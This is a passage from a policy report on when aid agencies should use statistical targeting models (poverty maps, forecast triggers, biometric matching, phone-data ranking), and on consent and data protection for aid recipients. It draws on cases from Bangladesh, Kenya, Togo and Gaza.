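| SAFE AI, 2026 | Ways to know about, understand and contest AI-influenced decisions | Nobody, unless a grant or contract requires it | Donors, through funding conditions; independent audit only planned |

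## Deciding whether a model may be used, and for which decisions

Most of these rules apply once an organisation has chosen to use a model. Whether it should use one depends on which decisions the model would inform. A satellite-based poverty map can be accurate enough for choosing districts but far too crude for taking a family off a ration list.

Agencies use models for four kinds of decision: choosing areas from a poverty map, releasing money before a disaster based on a forecast, matching identities to remove duplicate or ineligible people, and ranking households.

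| Decision | Who loses from an error | How fast | Can the agency undo it? | Does anyone receive a decision to contest? | What review is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing areas | Every poor household in an area ranked too low | Over the months the programme runs | Yes, but often only in the next round | No | Checks on the map before approval; sample visits outside the chosen areas |
| Releasing money on a forecast | Everyone in the disaster's path, if the trigger fails | Within days for a storm, months for a drought | No, although late aid still helps | No | Approval of the trigger beforehand; a second route to the money if it fails |
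| Matching identities | The person wrongly flagged, and their family | At the next distribution | The ration yes, but other consequences can last for years | Yes, if the agency tells them | A person checks every match before aid stops |
| Ranking households | The household left out | At the next distribution | The payments yes, missed meals and sold belongings no | Yes, if the agency tells them | Checks before the list takes effect; appeals; visits |

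Appeals can't correct errors in the first two rows, so the agency has to start any review itself.

### Choosing areas

Poverty maps work better across a whole country than within a small part of it. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken and colleagues tested area targeting in three neighbouring sub-districts of southern Bangladesh, using a deprivation map built from official statistics and satellite data. The poorest areas on the map contained 24% of the households the programme was meant to reach, compared with the 21% that a lottery would have found. Targeting smaller areas, down to single neighbourhoods, did no better. In Togo's national data, by contrast, choosing the poorest cantons did far better than a lottery. Most of the differences in the Bangladeshi sub-districts were between households in the same place, which a map of areas cannot show.

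Location can be more useful as one input to a household formula. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray (2025), in *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning*, trained separate models for clusters of neighbouring districts in Indonesia. The exclusion error for the poorest 40% was 20%, compared with 28% for ordinary machine learning. They tested the models on survey data, not in a live programme.

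An agency that uses a poverty map has time to review it, because it usually approves the list of areas weeks before it pays anyone. The reviewer can compare the map with any recent survey and ask local officials what has changed since the satellite images were taken, such as a flood or the arrival of displaced families. Staff can then visit a random sample of households inside and outside the chosen areas. If they find about as much poverty outside as inside, the map has failed, and the reviewer needs the authority to change the list.

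### Releasing money on a forecast

In anticipatory action, agencies agree in advance on a forecast threshold, a plan and a budget. When a forecast crosses this threshold, called the trigger, the money goes out before the disaster arrives. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund, CERF (2025), had committed $124.7 million to 25 of these schemes in 20 countries by November 2025.

The *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) from OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, shows how such a scheme works for cyclones in Bangladesh. About $8 million is arranged in advance, half of it from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), and a monitoring team follows the forecasts throughout the cyclone seasons. If a forecast meets the first threshold, usually three to five days before landfall, CERF pays the agencies the full amount, but they may use it only to prepare. If a forecast reaches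 the second threshold, they can start handing out aid "with no further approval required".

OCHA's summary of the procedure gives nobody the power to overrule a trigger once the forecast has reached it. The UN's emergency relief coordinator makes the human decision earlier, by endorsing the scheme, initially for two years. CERF describes the allocation after that as automated. But if a cyclone stays below the thresholds and still causes severe damage in the target districts, an "observational trigger" lets the agencies spend all the money.

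Officials can also add aid outside a scheme. When Typhoon Uwan approached the Philippines in November 2025, the scheme did not cover two of the threatened regions, and the agencies agreed that WFP would act there using the same trigger. Jamaica was not among the 20 countries with a scheme, but CERF granted $4 million after Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025.

So people can add to what the trigger releases but can't block it. This makes sense for storms because a veto would mostly cause delay. CERF activated its scheme in Cuba within four minutes of the forecast reaching the threshold, and the United Nations reports that the fund acted within two minutes of confirmation in the Philippines. A false alarm does little harm to a poor family that receives cash for a cyclone that turns away, but it does use up money. After the storms of autumn 2025, CERF had no pre-arranged funds left for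 Cuba, Haiti or the Philippines.

The trigger determines when the money goes out, but someone still has to choose the households, and there is time to review that choice. For floods in Bangladesh, WFP registered 500,000 households in advance so that it could send them mobile money quickly, according to Financial Protection Forum's *Anticipatory Action in Bangladesh* (2025). An agency can check such a list in the dry season, hear complaints about it and visit people missing from it, whereas it has a few days at most if it waits for the forecast.

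Malawi's 2016 drought shows what can happen when a payout trigger fails and nobody has planned for it. The government had bought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an insurer set up by African Union states, which paid out if a model estimated that enough people were affected. The model estimated 20,594, too few for a payout, according to Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance ‘too little, too late’ for Malawi drought, report finds*. WFP estimated that 6.5 million people were going hungry.

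The government's estimate was also far higher, so the insurer investigated. The satellite rainfall data was right, but African Risk Capacity (2016) found through household surveys that many farmers had switched to a maize that ripens in 90 days, while the model assumed one that takes 120 to 140 days. The rains had failed at a bad time for the faster maize. Correcting the model's assumption raised the estimate to about 2 million people, and the insurer agreed to pay $8.1 million.

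People did overrule the model, but the insurer didn't announce the payout until November, seven months after Malawi had declared an emergency. ActionAid, in *The wrong model for resilience*, blamed major defects in the model, the data and the process. The insurer maintained that its model was sound and that one of the inputs was wrong. The distinction hardly matters to a farmer waiting for food. Only the government, as the policyholder, had standing to dispute the result, and it could do so because it had a separate count of people in need. A trigger scheme should have such a count and a named person who can release money based on it.

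Forecasts of conflict and displacement need more caution than forecasts of storms. *Harnessing the potential of artificial intelligence for humanitarian action* (2022) points out that models trained on past data can miss changes in how people behave, and that reliable data are scarce in wars. An automatic payment based on wind speed is easier to defend than one based on a prediction of where people will flee.

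### Matching identities

Agencies compare fingerprints, faces, names or phone numbers to find people who have registered twice, or who appear on another list that makes them ineligible. These systems can take a family off the aid list even though they don't estimate need.

Even a very accurate system produces false matches, because it makes so many comparisons. Suppose the invented camp of 50,000 households holds one fingerprint record for each. To find duplicates, the system compares every record with every other, or about 1.25 billion pairs. If it wrongly matches one pair in ten million, it will flag about 125 pairs of unrelated people. If it also flags 500 real duplicates, a fifth of the flagged pairs are mistakes.

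Human review is practical here. Two staff members each checking 20 pairs a day would finish all 625 in just over three weeks. They can compare photographs and family details, and talk to the people concerned. Meanwhile, the agency can keep feeding everyone, though this means giving out some duplicate rations. If it stops the rations before investigating, innocent families go hungry while they wait.

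The reviewer also has to check whether a correct match justifies the decision based on it. In north-eastern Kenya, thousands of citizens registered as refugees during past droughts because the camps had food. When they later applied for national identity cards, officials refused them because their fingerprints were in the refugee database. The matches correctly showed that they had registered as refugees, not that they were foreigners. Errors of this kind could spread as agencies link their databases. In 2025, Kenya's national registry for social protection added 739,000 refugees and asylum seekers, according to WFP's *Kenya Annual Country Report 2025*.

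### Ranking households

A ranking error does more harm if the family already relies on the aid. If a model wrongly leaves a family out of a new cash grant, they are as poor as before. If it wrongly ends a family's ration, they may have to borrow, sell belongings or skip meals within weeks, and a later correction won't undo that. An agency therefore needs stronger evidence for using a model to end aid than for using one to start it. Studies from Afghanistan and Bangladesh show how strong the evidence tends to be.

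*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) covers 80 of the poorest villages in Afghanistan's Balkh province. A government programme had already identified "ultra-poor" households there. Villagers ranked their neighbours by wealth, and staff then visited the poorest to check criteria such as having no adult man with an income. The researchers treated the programme's choices as correct and tested which other methods would have reproduced them.

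Researchers matched 535 households to phone records and trained a machine-learning model on 797 measures of phone use. Each method selected 27% of the households, the share that the programme had classed as ultra-poor. The phone-based model found 42% of the ultra-poor households, compared with 49% for an index of household assets and 45% for measured consumption. Given one ultra-poor household and one other, the phone-based model ranked the ultra-poor one as poorer 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A combination of phone data, assets and consumption did so 78% of the time.

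The methods also made largely different mistakes, with an overlap only slightly above chance. An agency with two sources of data and few reviewers can therefore send the reviewers first to households that one method rejects and the other places among the poorest.

The phone-based model has no data on households without phones, so someone who knows the area has to decide where to put them in the queue for aid. In the Afghan survey, 28% of ultra-poor households had no phone, compared with 12% of the others. Aiken and colleagues simulated a programme that had records for every household with a phone. The model remained about as accurate as the survey methods if households without phones went to the front of the queue, but was barely better than a lottery if they went to the back. Putting them first isn't always right, however. In the Bangladesh study, households without phones were slightly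 better off than the rest, and people anywhere can hide a phone once they learn that owning one counts against them.

The Bangladesh study is the first direct comparison of a proxy means test, community ranking and phone data. It accompanied a 2023 programme in Cox's Bazar district that gave 22,000 households about $300 each and aimed to reach the poorest 21%. Aiken and colleagues measured the consumption of 5,006 households and obtained phone records from all four networks for those who consented. In each of 180 neighbourhoods, a meeting of 12 to 25 residents ranked the households. The researchers built the proxy means test and the phone-based model on three-quarters of the survey data and tested them on the rest. They repeated this with 100 random splits.

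| Method | Share of the poorest 21% it found |
|---|---|
| Proxy means test using 45 traits | 52% |
| Scorecard of ten questions | 42% |
| Phone metadata with machine learning | 32% |
| Community ranking | 26% |
| Area | 24% |
| Lottery | 21% |

Even the best method missed nearly half of the poorest households. The scorecard is based on questions about things like wall material and whether the family owns a fan, and clearly beat a model that used 1,578 measures of phone use. An agency that can reach people to ask ten questions should probably do that first.

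The argument for phone data is its low cost. Once the model exists, scoring another household costs almost nothing, while the proxy means test cost $1.25 per household in Bangladesh and typically costs about $4 elsewhere. To weigh cost against accuracy, the researchers fixed a total budget, subtracted the cost of screening and divided the rest equally among the selected households. They measured each household's welfare as c^(1−σ)/(1−σ), where c is its consumption and σ is 3. Under this formula, an extra dollar adds eight times as much welfare for a household that consumes half as much.

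For the Bangladesh programme, which had about $5 million and screened 100,000 households, the proxy means test achieved 58.5% of the welfare gain that perfect, free targeting would have brought. Phone data achieved 45.1%, community ranking 38.8% and a lottery 32.6%. In Togo, where a similar budget had to cover 207,000 households and screening cost more, phone data did slightly better than the proxy means test, at 68.1% against 65.7%.

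The choice between phone data and a proxy means test depends on the budget per household screened. If the test costs $4 per household, phone data are the better choice when that budget is below about $15 in Bangladesh or $51 in Togo. Of 95 countries' social assistance budgets, 66 were above both thresholds, which favours the proxy means test, and 10 were below both, which favours phone data.

These calculations include the cost of screening but not of appeals or visits to excluded families. A less accurate model creates more work for reviewers, so phone data would be less cost-effective in a programme that pays for proper review. On the other hand, the calculations assume fresh data, and the researchers cite an estimate that proxy means tests lose 9 percentage points of accuracy for each year their data age.

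Community ranking did badly at finding households with low consumption, but residents may have been using other criteria; for example, they were more likely to choose widows and widowers. In a later survey of 1,100 households, people were 35 percentage points more likely to call the community process fair than the phone-based one. That comparison is unreliable because the two programmes paid very different amounts and the organisers had explained almost nothing about how the phone-based targeting worked. In an earlier experiment in Niger, people considered a proxy means test more legitimate than community choice.

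All the methods work poorly when people are similarly poor. When the researchers simulated targeting within small groups of uniformly poor households in Bangladesh, accuracy was low. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray cite a comparison of nine programmes in six countries of the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. In those programmes, proxy means tests and community choice both had limited success where nearly everyone had a low income. In many refugee camps, too, nearly everyone has a low income.

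### The case for equal shares

In August 2025, Kenya stopped giving equal food rations in its refugee camps and sorted refugees into four categories of need. The two categories judged least needy received nothing at first. Bakewell, Bruni and Sterck, who interviewed refugees in Kakuma, argue that fine-grained targeting makes no sense in such a camp. Their article for The New Humanitarian was republished by allAfrica as *Why It's a Bad Idea to Triage Refugee Food Aid*.

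The researchers argue that giving food to a family that could manage without it does little harm in Kakuma, because virtually everyone is poor and those with slightly more are expected to share. But wrongly cutting off a family can lead to deaths. Refugees told the researchers that they were selling belongings, taking apart their shelters and living on one meal a day. Incomes in the camp also change constantly, so an agency that wants accurate categories has to keep collecting data, checking them and hearing appeals, which uses money that could have bought food.

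Agencies reply that equal shares of a very small budget leave the worst-off without enough. By mid-2025, WFP could afford only 32% of the minimum food basket for refugees in Kenya, the lowest level ever there. A family with a shop can add to such a ration, but a disabled person living alone may not be able to. By the end of the year, the most vulnerable refugees were getting 60%, but extra donor money paid for that increase, so it doesn't show what targeting achieved.

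The disagreement depends on how little food a family can survive on. In the invented camp, using the model means that 24,000 of the 30,000 households in need get full rations and the other 6,000 get nothing. Equal shares would give all 50,000 households 60% of a ration. If a family can get by on half a ration, equal shares give everyone enough, while the model leaves 6,000 families without enough food. If a family needs at least 70%, equal shares leave all 30,000 families in need without enough, while the model still leaves only 6,000. To settle this, an agency needs evidence on what happens to people at each ration size, which improving the model won't provide.

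An agency also needs to know how many families could manage without aid. WFP reports that 82% of refugee households in Kenya depended entirely on assistance in 2025. Even if WFP had identified the other 18% perfectly and divided their food among the rest, a ration of 32% would have risen only to about 39%. The new scheme at first cut off about a third of Kakuma's refugees. If the camp resembled the refugee population as a whole, more than four in ten of those people had nothing else to live on. These figures favour the view of Bakewell and colleagues.

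Other parts of their argument are less secure. Sharing between neighbours should reduce the harm to wrongly excluded families as well as the waste from generous rations. Bakewell and colleagues report that sharing broke down because families had less to give and didn't want to reveal their category. That is plausible, but it means nobody can count on sharing once some families have been cut off. Their claim that errors were widespread also comes from interviews, not a measured error rate. Still, none of the refugees they interviewed, even those in the most favoured category, supported the new system.

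One round of proxy means testing typically costs $4 per household. For a family of five receiving $4 a person each month, that would be less than 2% of a year's aid. Four rounds a year would cost nearly 7% of it, not counting the cost of any appeals. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* notes that researchers have rarely compared the benefit of more accurate tests with the benefit of handing out more money.

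Agencies can also combine the two approaches by giving everyone a basic ration and adding a supplement for people in simple categories. A family left out by mistake then loses the supplement but still gets the basic ration. This seems better for a camp like Kakuma than either strict equality or a list that leaves some people with nothing.

### A test to apply before using a model

An agency can work through four questions before it commits to a model, and a donor or auditor can ask to see the answers.

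1. **Are there enough people who could manage without the aid?** Staff can visit a random sample of about 400 households, which gives an estimate accurate to within roughly five percentage points. If fewer households could manage than the budget would leave out, no model should be used to end anyone's aid. Equal shares are the better choice if each share is enough to prevent serious hunger. If it isn't, the agency can give larger rations to simple categories that people can check for themselves, such as households with a child under two. Community choice is an option where neighbours know one another and trust whoever runs the meeting.

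2. **Does the model beat the simple methods here?** The agency should test it on the same sample, at the real cut-off, against a lottery, a short scorecard and community ranking. A result from another country isn't enough, given how differently phone data performed in Togo and Bangladesh. The comparison should include the cost of reviewing each method's mistakes.

3. **Can a reviewer reach a wrongly excluded family before it comes to harm?** If not, the model may add families to the list, but a person has to confirm each removal. If there are too many removals to check, the agency is removing too many people at once.

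4. **Who will notice an error if no individual receives a decision?** For a poverty map or a forecast trigger, the agency needs an independent source of information, such as sample visits or a government count, and a named person who can act on it.

A model can reasonably be used to make decisions without human review when people have approved its rules in advance, delay would do serious harm, and its most likely mistake is to give aid to someone who needed it less. Cyclone triggers meet these conditions. First emergency payments to people who were not already receiving aid also do, provided that people the model misses have another way to get aid. A person should decide, using the model's output only as advice, whether to end a family's aid, treat two records as the same person or leave out a whole district.

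## Telling people how their data are used, and when consent means anything

Every targeting model needs data about people, and agencies often ask for consent before they collect it. But most people who register for emergency aid need it too badly to refuse, so an agency can't tell from a signature what they would have chosen otherwise. Consent is therefore a weak substitute for later review, even when the applicant knew that a model would decide. The GDPR partly allows this substitution, since explicit consent is one of the exceptions to its rule on automated decisions.

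### Four conditions, tested at a registration desk

The ICRC's data protection rules define consent as a "freely given, specific and informed" indication of a person's wishes. Data protection laws commonly add that people must be able to withdraw it. Suppose a mother of four arrives at the invented camp. A clerk will put her household on the list if she gives her name, family details, phone number and fingerprints, and signs a form.

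To give informed consent, a woman registering for aid needs to know what the agency records, who will receive it, what a model will infer from it and what could go wrong. A clerk can explain a fingerprint scanner in a minute, but it takes much longer to explain that a model will compare her with several thousand strangers to estimate what she eats, and there are 200 people in the queue behind her. The clerk may not know which contractor will hold the data next year.

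Specific consent covers one stated purpose. A form that permits use "for humanitarian purposes" is not specific, because it would cover almost anything an agency does. During a drought, some Kenyan citizens gave their fingerprints to get food. They later could not get identity cards because of those fingerprints, a use they had not agreed to.

Consent is freely given only if a person can refuse without losing out. People who depend on aid can't, however well an agency explains how it will use their data. In October 2026, 1.4 million people in Gaza needed aid to survive, according to The Standard's *UN agency slashes Gaza food aid over funding, warns needs persist*. Few of them could realistically refuse to register.

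She can withdraw her consent later, but if that ends her ration, her choice is no freer than it was at the desk. Withdrawal also can't undo some uses of her data. Her records still affect a model trained on them unless someone retrains it without them, and she can't change her fingerprints after another organisation has copied them.

### Why agencies rely on other legal grounds

Data protection law requires a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is only one of several. The ICRC's *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action* (first edited by Kuner and Marelli, 2017; new edition 2024) advises that many humanitarian organisations can't rely on consent for most of their work. People in an emergency often have no real choice, and they can't easily judge the risks of complex technology. If an agency can't provide the aid without the data, the handbook rules out consent as the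 basis.

It suggests two main alternatives. Vital interest covers data that an agency needs to protect somebody's life, health, dignity or safety, such as a list of families for food distribution after an earthquake. Public interest covers work under a mandate in national or international law, which suits UNHCR, WFP and the ICRC itself. A charity without such a mandate may be able to rely on its legitimate interest in carrying out its mission, if people's rights do not outweigh it.

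All of these require the data to be necessary, which the handbook distinguishes from merely convenient. CartONG's *Legal bases for Data processing*, an explainer for aid workers, likewise says that an organisation has no legal basis for using data if it can reasonably achieve its purpose without them. During Togo's lockdown, the government had a strong argument that it needed phone data, because it had no register of the poor and no safe way to visit them. In the Bangladesh study, a ten-question scorecard found more of the poorest households than phone data did, so an agency that can send interviewers there would struggle to make the same argument.

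CartONG notes that an organisation can't invoke vital interest for health data or other special categories if the person is capable of giving consent. Under the GDPR, these categories include fingerprints used to identify someone. A European charity therefore can't use vital interest to fingerprint the mother at the desk, because she is conscious and able to answer, and her consent is doubtful because she needs the food. Unless a specific law permits the collection, the safest solution is to offer her a photo card instead. Having that choice would also make any consent to fingerprinting more credible.

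A charity that relies on vital interest or public interest, rather than consent, as its legal basis for using data to choose recipients will usually need a person to take a real part in each decision, because neither basis is among the exceptions in Article 22.

The agency must still tell people what it is doing, collect no more data than it needs, assess the risks beforehand, keep the data secure and delete them when the purpose ends. People can also object, and under the handbook the agency should stop using their data if they give a good reason and it has no other necessary ground for continuing. *Basic principles of data protection*, the handbook's second chapter, allows agencies to inform people through public notices, or individually later. That is reasonable when people urgently need rations, but a poster put up after the model has scored everyone leaves little time to object.

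This approach makes the agency responsible for judging the risk, which is fairer than asking a hungry person to accept it. But it also lets the agency decide for itself what counts as necessary. At a UN agency, no outside regulator checks that judgement, so a donor should ask to see the risk assessment.

### Fingerprints and the Rohingya lists

The best time to ask people for meaningful consent is when they register at a desk, because they can talk with the clerk. What happened to Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh shows how this can still go wrong.

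More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh from August 2017, after the Myanmar army attacked their villages. From 2018, UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered them, and each refugee received a "smart card" that they needed to get aid. In June 2021, after the army had seized power in Myanmar, Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had given Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could judge who might return.

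Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees about their registration. Nearly all remembered staff presenting registration as the way to get aid, without mentioning Myanmar. The receipt recorded a "yes" or "no" to sharing data with Myanmar's government, but it was in English, which few of them could read. One man who was asked about sharing his data thought he would not get the card if he refused.

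UNHCR denied wrongdoing. It said staff had asked each family expressly, and separately from other questions, whether Bangladesh could share their data with Myanmar, and that families who refused received the same aid.

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Staff could have read out the question correctly to people who already thought they had to cooperate to get food. No one can tell from twenty-four interviews how often staff skipped the question among hundreds of thousands of people, or from instructions to staff what refugees believed would happen if they refused. UNHCR could have reduced the doubt by issuing the card first, asking about Myanmar on another day, and then asking a sample of refugees to explain in their own words what they had agreed to.

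A recorded refusal protects people only if every organisation that holds the data respects it. Under the ICRC's handbook, agencies should keep any limits on consent attached to the data wherever the data go, and should not transfer data without either a record of consent or another legal basis. In a joint registration, however, the host government also holds the data, and the agency may be unable to stop the government from sharing them.

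A commercial contractor presents a similar risk. Cash Hub (2026), a Red Cross and Red Crescent resource on cash aid, warns in guidelines on outside service providers that a humanitarian organisation loses control of data once it transfers them, and that authorities may put pressure on the provider. An agency should therefore decide what data it can safely hand over before it asks people for consent. If it could not safely share the full record with a hostile government, it should think hard before creating that record with a partner that might pass it on to one.

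### The Gaza breach

People can also lose control of their data without anyone deciding to share them. On 14 May 2026, intruders broke into the application that people in Gaza use to register for WFP food and cash. *Data of 600000 Gaza households exposed in WFP cyber attack*, by Goldberg and Loy, reports that they gained access to the names, identity numbers, phone numbers and locations of about 600,000 households, in what may be the largest known breach of aid recipients' data. The Record reported that the locations included neighbourhoods. Taz's *Linke fordert Aufklärung* (2026) estimates that, at three people per household, the breach would cover 1.8 million people, nearly the whole population.

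WFP told the people affected on 31 May, 17 days after the attack. It said it had shut down the platform and strengthened its security, that aid would continue through other systems, and that nobody had to register again. It warned people about anyone claiming to represent WFP and asking for information or money. WFP also said the intrusion did not reach its other data systems.

An anonymous whistleblower told Goldberg and Loy that an outside expert had warned WFP of weaknesses two days before the breach, that headquarters had assured local staff the problem was solved, and that as of 31 May WFP had not assessed the risk to people in Gaza. WFP did not answer questions about the timeline, so these claims remain unconfirmed. However, a 2022 audit of WFP's Palestine operations had found that nobody had assessed or reduced the risks of collecting personal data there. By autumn, taz reported, it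 was still unclear who had taken the data or why, and WFP had not replied to the newspaper's questions. Experts feared that armed forces or intelligence services could use the data to locate people.

A consent form could not have prevented this breach, because intruders took details that families had already given to WFP, perhaps willingly. The intruders would have found less if the system had held fewer details. *WFP must protect Palestinian data*, a statement by the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, asks WFP to collect identity numbers and locations only where it needs them to deliver aid. It also asks for a published risk assessment and a guarantee that no party to the conflict will receive the data.

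WFP had good reasons to build the application. People in Gaza used to queue for hours and pay for travel to register. WFP says that online registration cut the cost from $12 to $0.50 per household and saved $9.4 million, which it spent on food and other essentials. But the design meant that a single intrusion could expose nearly everyone's details. An agency can store locations separately from names, or delete a family's exact location after assigning them to a distribution point, and still keep much of the saving.

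The breach also shows why the notice people receive at registration should cover data security. A family that knows its address will be kept on file can decide whether to give a nearby landmark instead, but it can do very little seventeen days after a theft.

### What people in rural Togo wanted

Agencies often guess what recipients think about privacy. Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024) asked people in rural Togo for their views in *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, after the Novissi programme had used phone records to choose recipients. The team, which included Aiken and Blumenstock from the original Novissi study, began by interviewing 16 people by phone. Many could talk at length about Novissi but struggled with questions about data. Some wrongly thought that phone companies recorded what they said and wrote, and others did not know how precisely the records located them.

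The researchers then made laminated picture cards of a phone, a text message, a map and mobile money. In a second round, with 20 people in two villages, the cards helped people understand which data existed, but many still could not imagine a good or bad use for the data. In early 2023 the researchers asked 32 people in three villages about privacy, starting with what they would hide from others and why.

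Most of the 32 people worried about what those close to them might find out or do. Fourteen mentioned shame, such as neighbours learning that they could not feed their family. Nine feared jealousy, which could lead to witchcraft against them, and six feared losing control of their money, usually to a spouse. When 15 of them also discussed phone metadata, 11 raised this loss of control. Mobile-money balances and transfers worried them most. One woman said that if her husband learned of her earnings, he would take the money and spend it on drink.

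The government worried them much less. Several people said it was far away and could not gossip about or envy them, and some hoped it would send help if it knew how poor they were. The exception was a 60-year-old man who felt that a phone left its owner with nowhere to hide.

Thirteen people then considered four hypothetical ways the government could use phone data. All of them supported using the data to give money to the poorest or to time announcements around religious services, but opposed using the data to force poor people to work or to punish those who did not practise a religion. Ten raised doubts about accuracy; one woman pointed out that the money in somebody's account may belong to another person.

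This is good evidence that privacy rules written only with governments in mind would miss what these villagers feared, but weaker evidence that they trusted the government. Interviewees often thought at first that the researchers came from Novissi, which gave them a reason to sound grateful, and village committees helped recruit them. Kahn and colleagues also warn that if a topic did not come up in an interview, that does not mean the person disagreed with it. People who have fled a government's army would probably answer very differently.

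The interviews did not measure how many people would let an aid programme use their phone records, and a high number would need careful interpretation. In the earlier phone surveys from which the team drew its first 16 interviewees, 28,174 of 28,902 people (97%) agreed to further contact about research, which may reflect real interest, politeness or hope of aid. In the villages, the researchers told everyone they could refuse the interview and have an off-the-record conversation instead, so that neighbours would think they had taken part. Nobody chose this, and the researchers can't know whether that was because everyone was willing. An aid agency could still offer the same option.

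### Phone records and the other people in them

An agency can ask applicants by message for permission to use their phone records. The applicant dials a code, hears or reads a short explanation, and presses one key to agree or another to choose a different method. If they agree, the phone company calculates a score from their past calls and sends it to the agency.

The explanation has to be very short, because a single text message holds 160 characters in the Latin alphabet and only 70 in scripts such as Bengali or Arabic. None of the 32 people interviewed in Togo had gone beyond middle school, and nine had no formal education. A recorded message in the local language, with a free number for questions, would work better than text. Even wording that seems harmless needs testing. Kahn and colleagues told their interpreters to say that phone companies "recorded" data, because "knew" suggested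 that somebody at the company was reading about each customer.

Many projects have used phone records without asking subscribers for consent. Kahn and colleagues note that phone companies control the records, and that local laws and research ethics boards often don't require consent. In Novissi, the model scored every subscriber, including people who never applied. A programme that takes consent seriously should score only applicants who have agreed, plus a separate survey group that has agreed to help train the model.

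Even then, one applicant's consent lets the model use records of calls with perhaps dozens of relatives, customers and friends who haven't agreed. Someone who refuses still appears in the records of everyone who calls them. No agency could get permission from all these people, so individual consent can't fully justify the use of phone records. The agency also has to show that it needs the records and limit how using them affects applicants' contacts.

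The simplest limit is for the phone company to calculate the score on its own computers and pass on only the result, so the agency never sees whom the applicant called. This protects the contacts but makes human review harder, because a reviewer who has only the score can't see what is wrong with it. The company could keep the summary behind each score, such as the number of active days or the months with no records, until the appeal period ends, and release it without any phone numbers if the applicant asks for a review. Deleting everything on the day of the decision would be better for privacy, but it would leave the reviewer with nothing to check.

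Phone messages can also reveal private information to an applicant's family. Novissi sent rejected applicants a text saying they did not qualify. On a shared phone, a husband might learn from such a text that his wife had applied, or from a payment message that she now had money. Applicants should be able to choose a neutral message or collect the answer in person.

### Satellite images and group privacy

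Individual consent is impossible for a poverty map made from satellite images, because a satellite photographs a whole district at once. Nobody in the district can ask to have their own roof removed from the image, and the agency may not know who lives under it.

Data protection law is also of little help here. The averages used to decide which of Togo's cantons were eligible for Novissi did not identify anyone, although they affected every poor resident.

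Scholars call the interest at stake group privacy. In a 2017 book of that name, Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot developed the idea that what others infer about a group can harm its members, even if nobody can identify any one of them. A map that shows where newly arrived families have settled could help an aid agency send water, but a militia could also use it to drive those families out without knowing their names.

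Removing personal details doesn't solve this problem, because the danger comes from revealing where the group is. The agency can instead control how precise the map is, who receives it and when. In a peaceful country, it can publish canton averages so that residents can contest them. In a war, it may have to keep the detailed map secret, which protects people but also prevents them from seeing if they have been ranked too low. Somebody independent of the team that made the map should then examine it on their behalf.

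Community consultation can do part of what consent would have done. Before the agency uses the map, residents can learn that it exists and what it is for. They can point out, for example, that a charity supplied the metal roofs after a cyclone, so the roofs don't indicate wealth. They can also describe dangers that an analyst in another country would not think of, and object as a group to publication. But the consultation is only a briefing unless the agency decides beforehand which objections would change the map or stop its release, and reports back on what it changed.

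Consultation can't replace each person's permission. A village chief does not necessarily speak for women, tenants or a minority at the edge of the village, so staff should meet these groups separately and ask them about the chief's account. A chief also should not consent to the use of phone records on villagers' behalf. Kahn and colleagues point out that giving a community representative, such as a village elder, control of data might satisfy experts who worry about governments and companies, but could reveal sensitive information to the very people villagers want to hide it from. Staff can reasonably discuss a map of the district with a chief, but should not reveal which household the model ranked as poorest.

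### What a notice should contain

A good notice tells people what they need to know in order to object, choose another method or protect themselves. For a programme that uses phone records in the invented camp, a clerk or a recorded voice could read out the following:

> We have money for some of the families here, and we want to choose those who need it most. To help us choose, we would like your phone company to look at its records of your phone. The records show when you called or sent messages, which numbers, roughly where you were, and the mobile money you sent or received. They do not contain what you said or wrote. A computer will use the records to guess how poor your family is. It makes many mistakes. If we leave you out, you can ask a person to look at your case, and that person can change the answer. The phone company will send us a score. It will not send us your records or the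 numbers you called. Six people in our office can see your score. We will not show it to your family, your neighbours or the camp leaders. We will delete your score on 30 June. Until then, someone could steal it. If that happens, we will tell you within three days, by message and by radio. You can say no. We will ask you ten questions about your home instead, and you will have the same chance of getting the same money, on the same day. If you change your mind later, you can call this free number or tell any of our staff.

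Each sentence in the notice is a promise that somebody has to keep. If the host government will receive a copy of the data, the notice must name that government and explain what it may do with them. If the agency can't resist a court order, it should not promise that the police will never see the scores. A notice about fingerprints would also have to explain that people can't change their fingerprints if the data are stolen. For a satellite map, the agency would replace the part about refusing with the date of the community meeting and the name of the person who can change the map.

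Before using the notice, staff can read it to about 20 people from different groups and ask each what the agency will record, who will see it and what happens if they refuse. If several people think someone will listen to their calls, or that refusal means no money, the wording has failed. The test takes a day or two. Staff should repeat it after registration begins, because clerks in a hurry shorten what they read out.

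### Making refusal possible

Telling people that they may refuse achieves nothing if they lose the aid by refusing. People who refuse need another way to get the same aid, with the same amount, the same payment date and a fair chance of selection.

People who refuse phone scoring can instead answer a ten-question scorecard, as can people without phones. Judging by the Bangladesh results, this need not make their assessment worse. People who refuse fingerprints can use a photo card, although staff will need to check for duplicates by other means.

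The agency must also ensure that a missing phone score doesn't lower a household's priority. Scores from the two methods are not directly comparable, so the agency should reserve a share of places for households assessed by each method. The camp has places for 60% of its households, so if 2,500 households refuse phone scoring and a sample shows that they are about as poor as the rest, 1,500 places should go to them. Reviewers can later check whether similar households were equally likely to get a place under either method.

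Some better-off people may refuse to let the agency use their phone records because they expect the records to count against them. This is a fair objection to offering a choice, but refusing does not qualify them for aid. They still have to answer the questions, and staff can visit some of them to check the answers. The problem would be bigger if the agency gave priority to everyone who refused.

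Offering in-person registration alongside the digital route costs money, but much less than registering everyone in person. Suppose registration costs in the camp match WFP's figures for Gaza, and one household in 20 refuses the digital route. Registering those 2,500 households in person would cost $30,000, and registering the other 47,500 online would cost about $24,000. Registering all of them in person would cost $600,000. These figures leave out the difficulty of reaching people under bombardment, where an agency may have no safe way to run a registration desk. If it can't run one, the agency should admit that people have no choice, rely on a legal basis other than consent, and collect only the data it needs to deliver the food.

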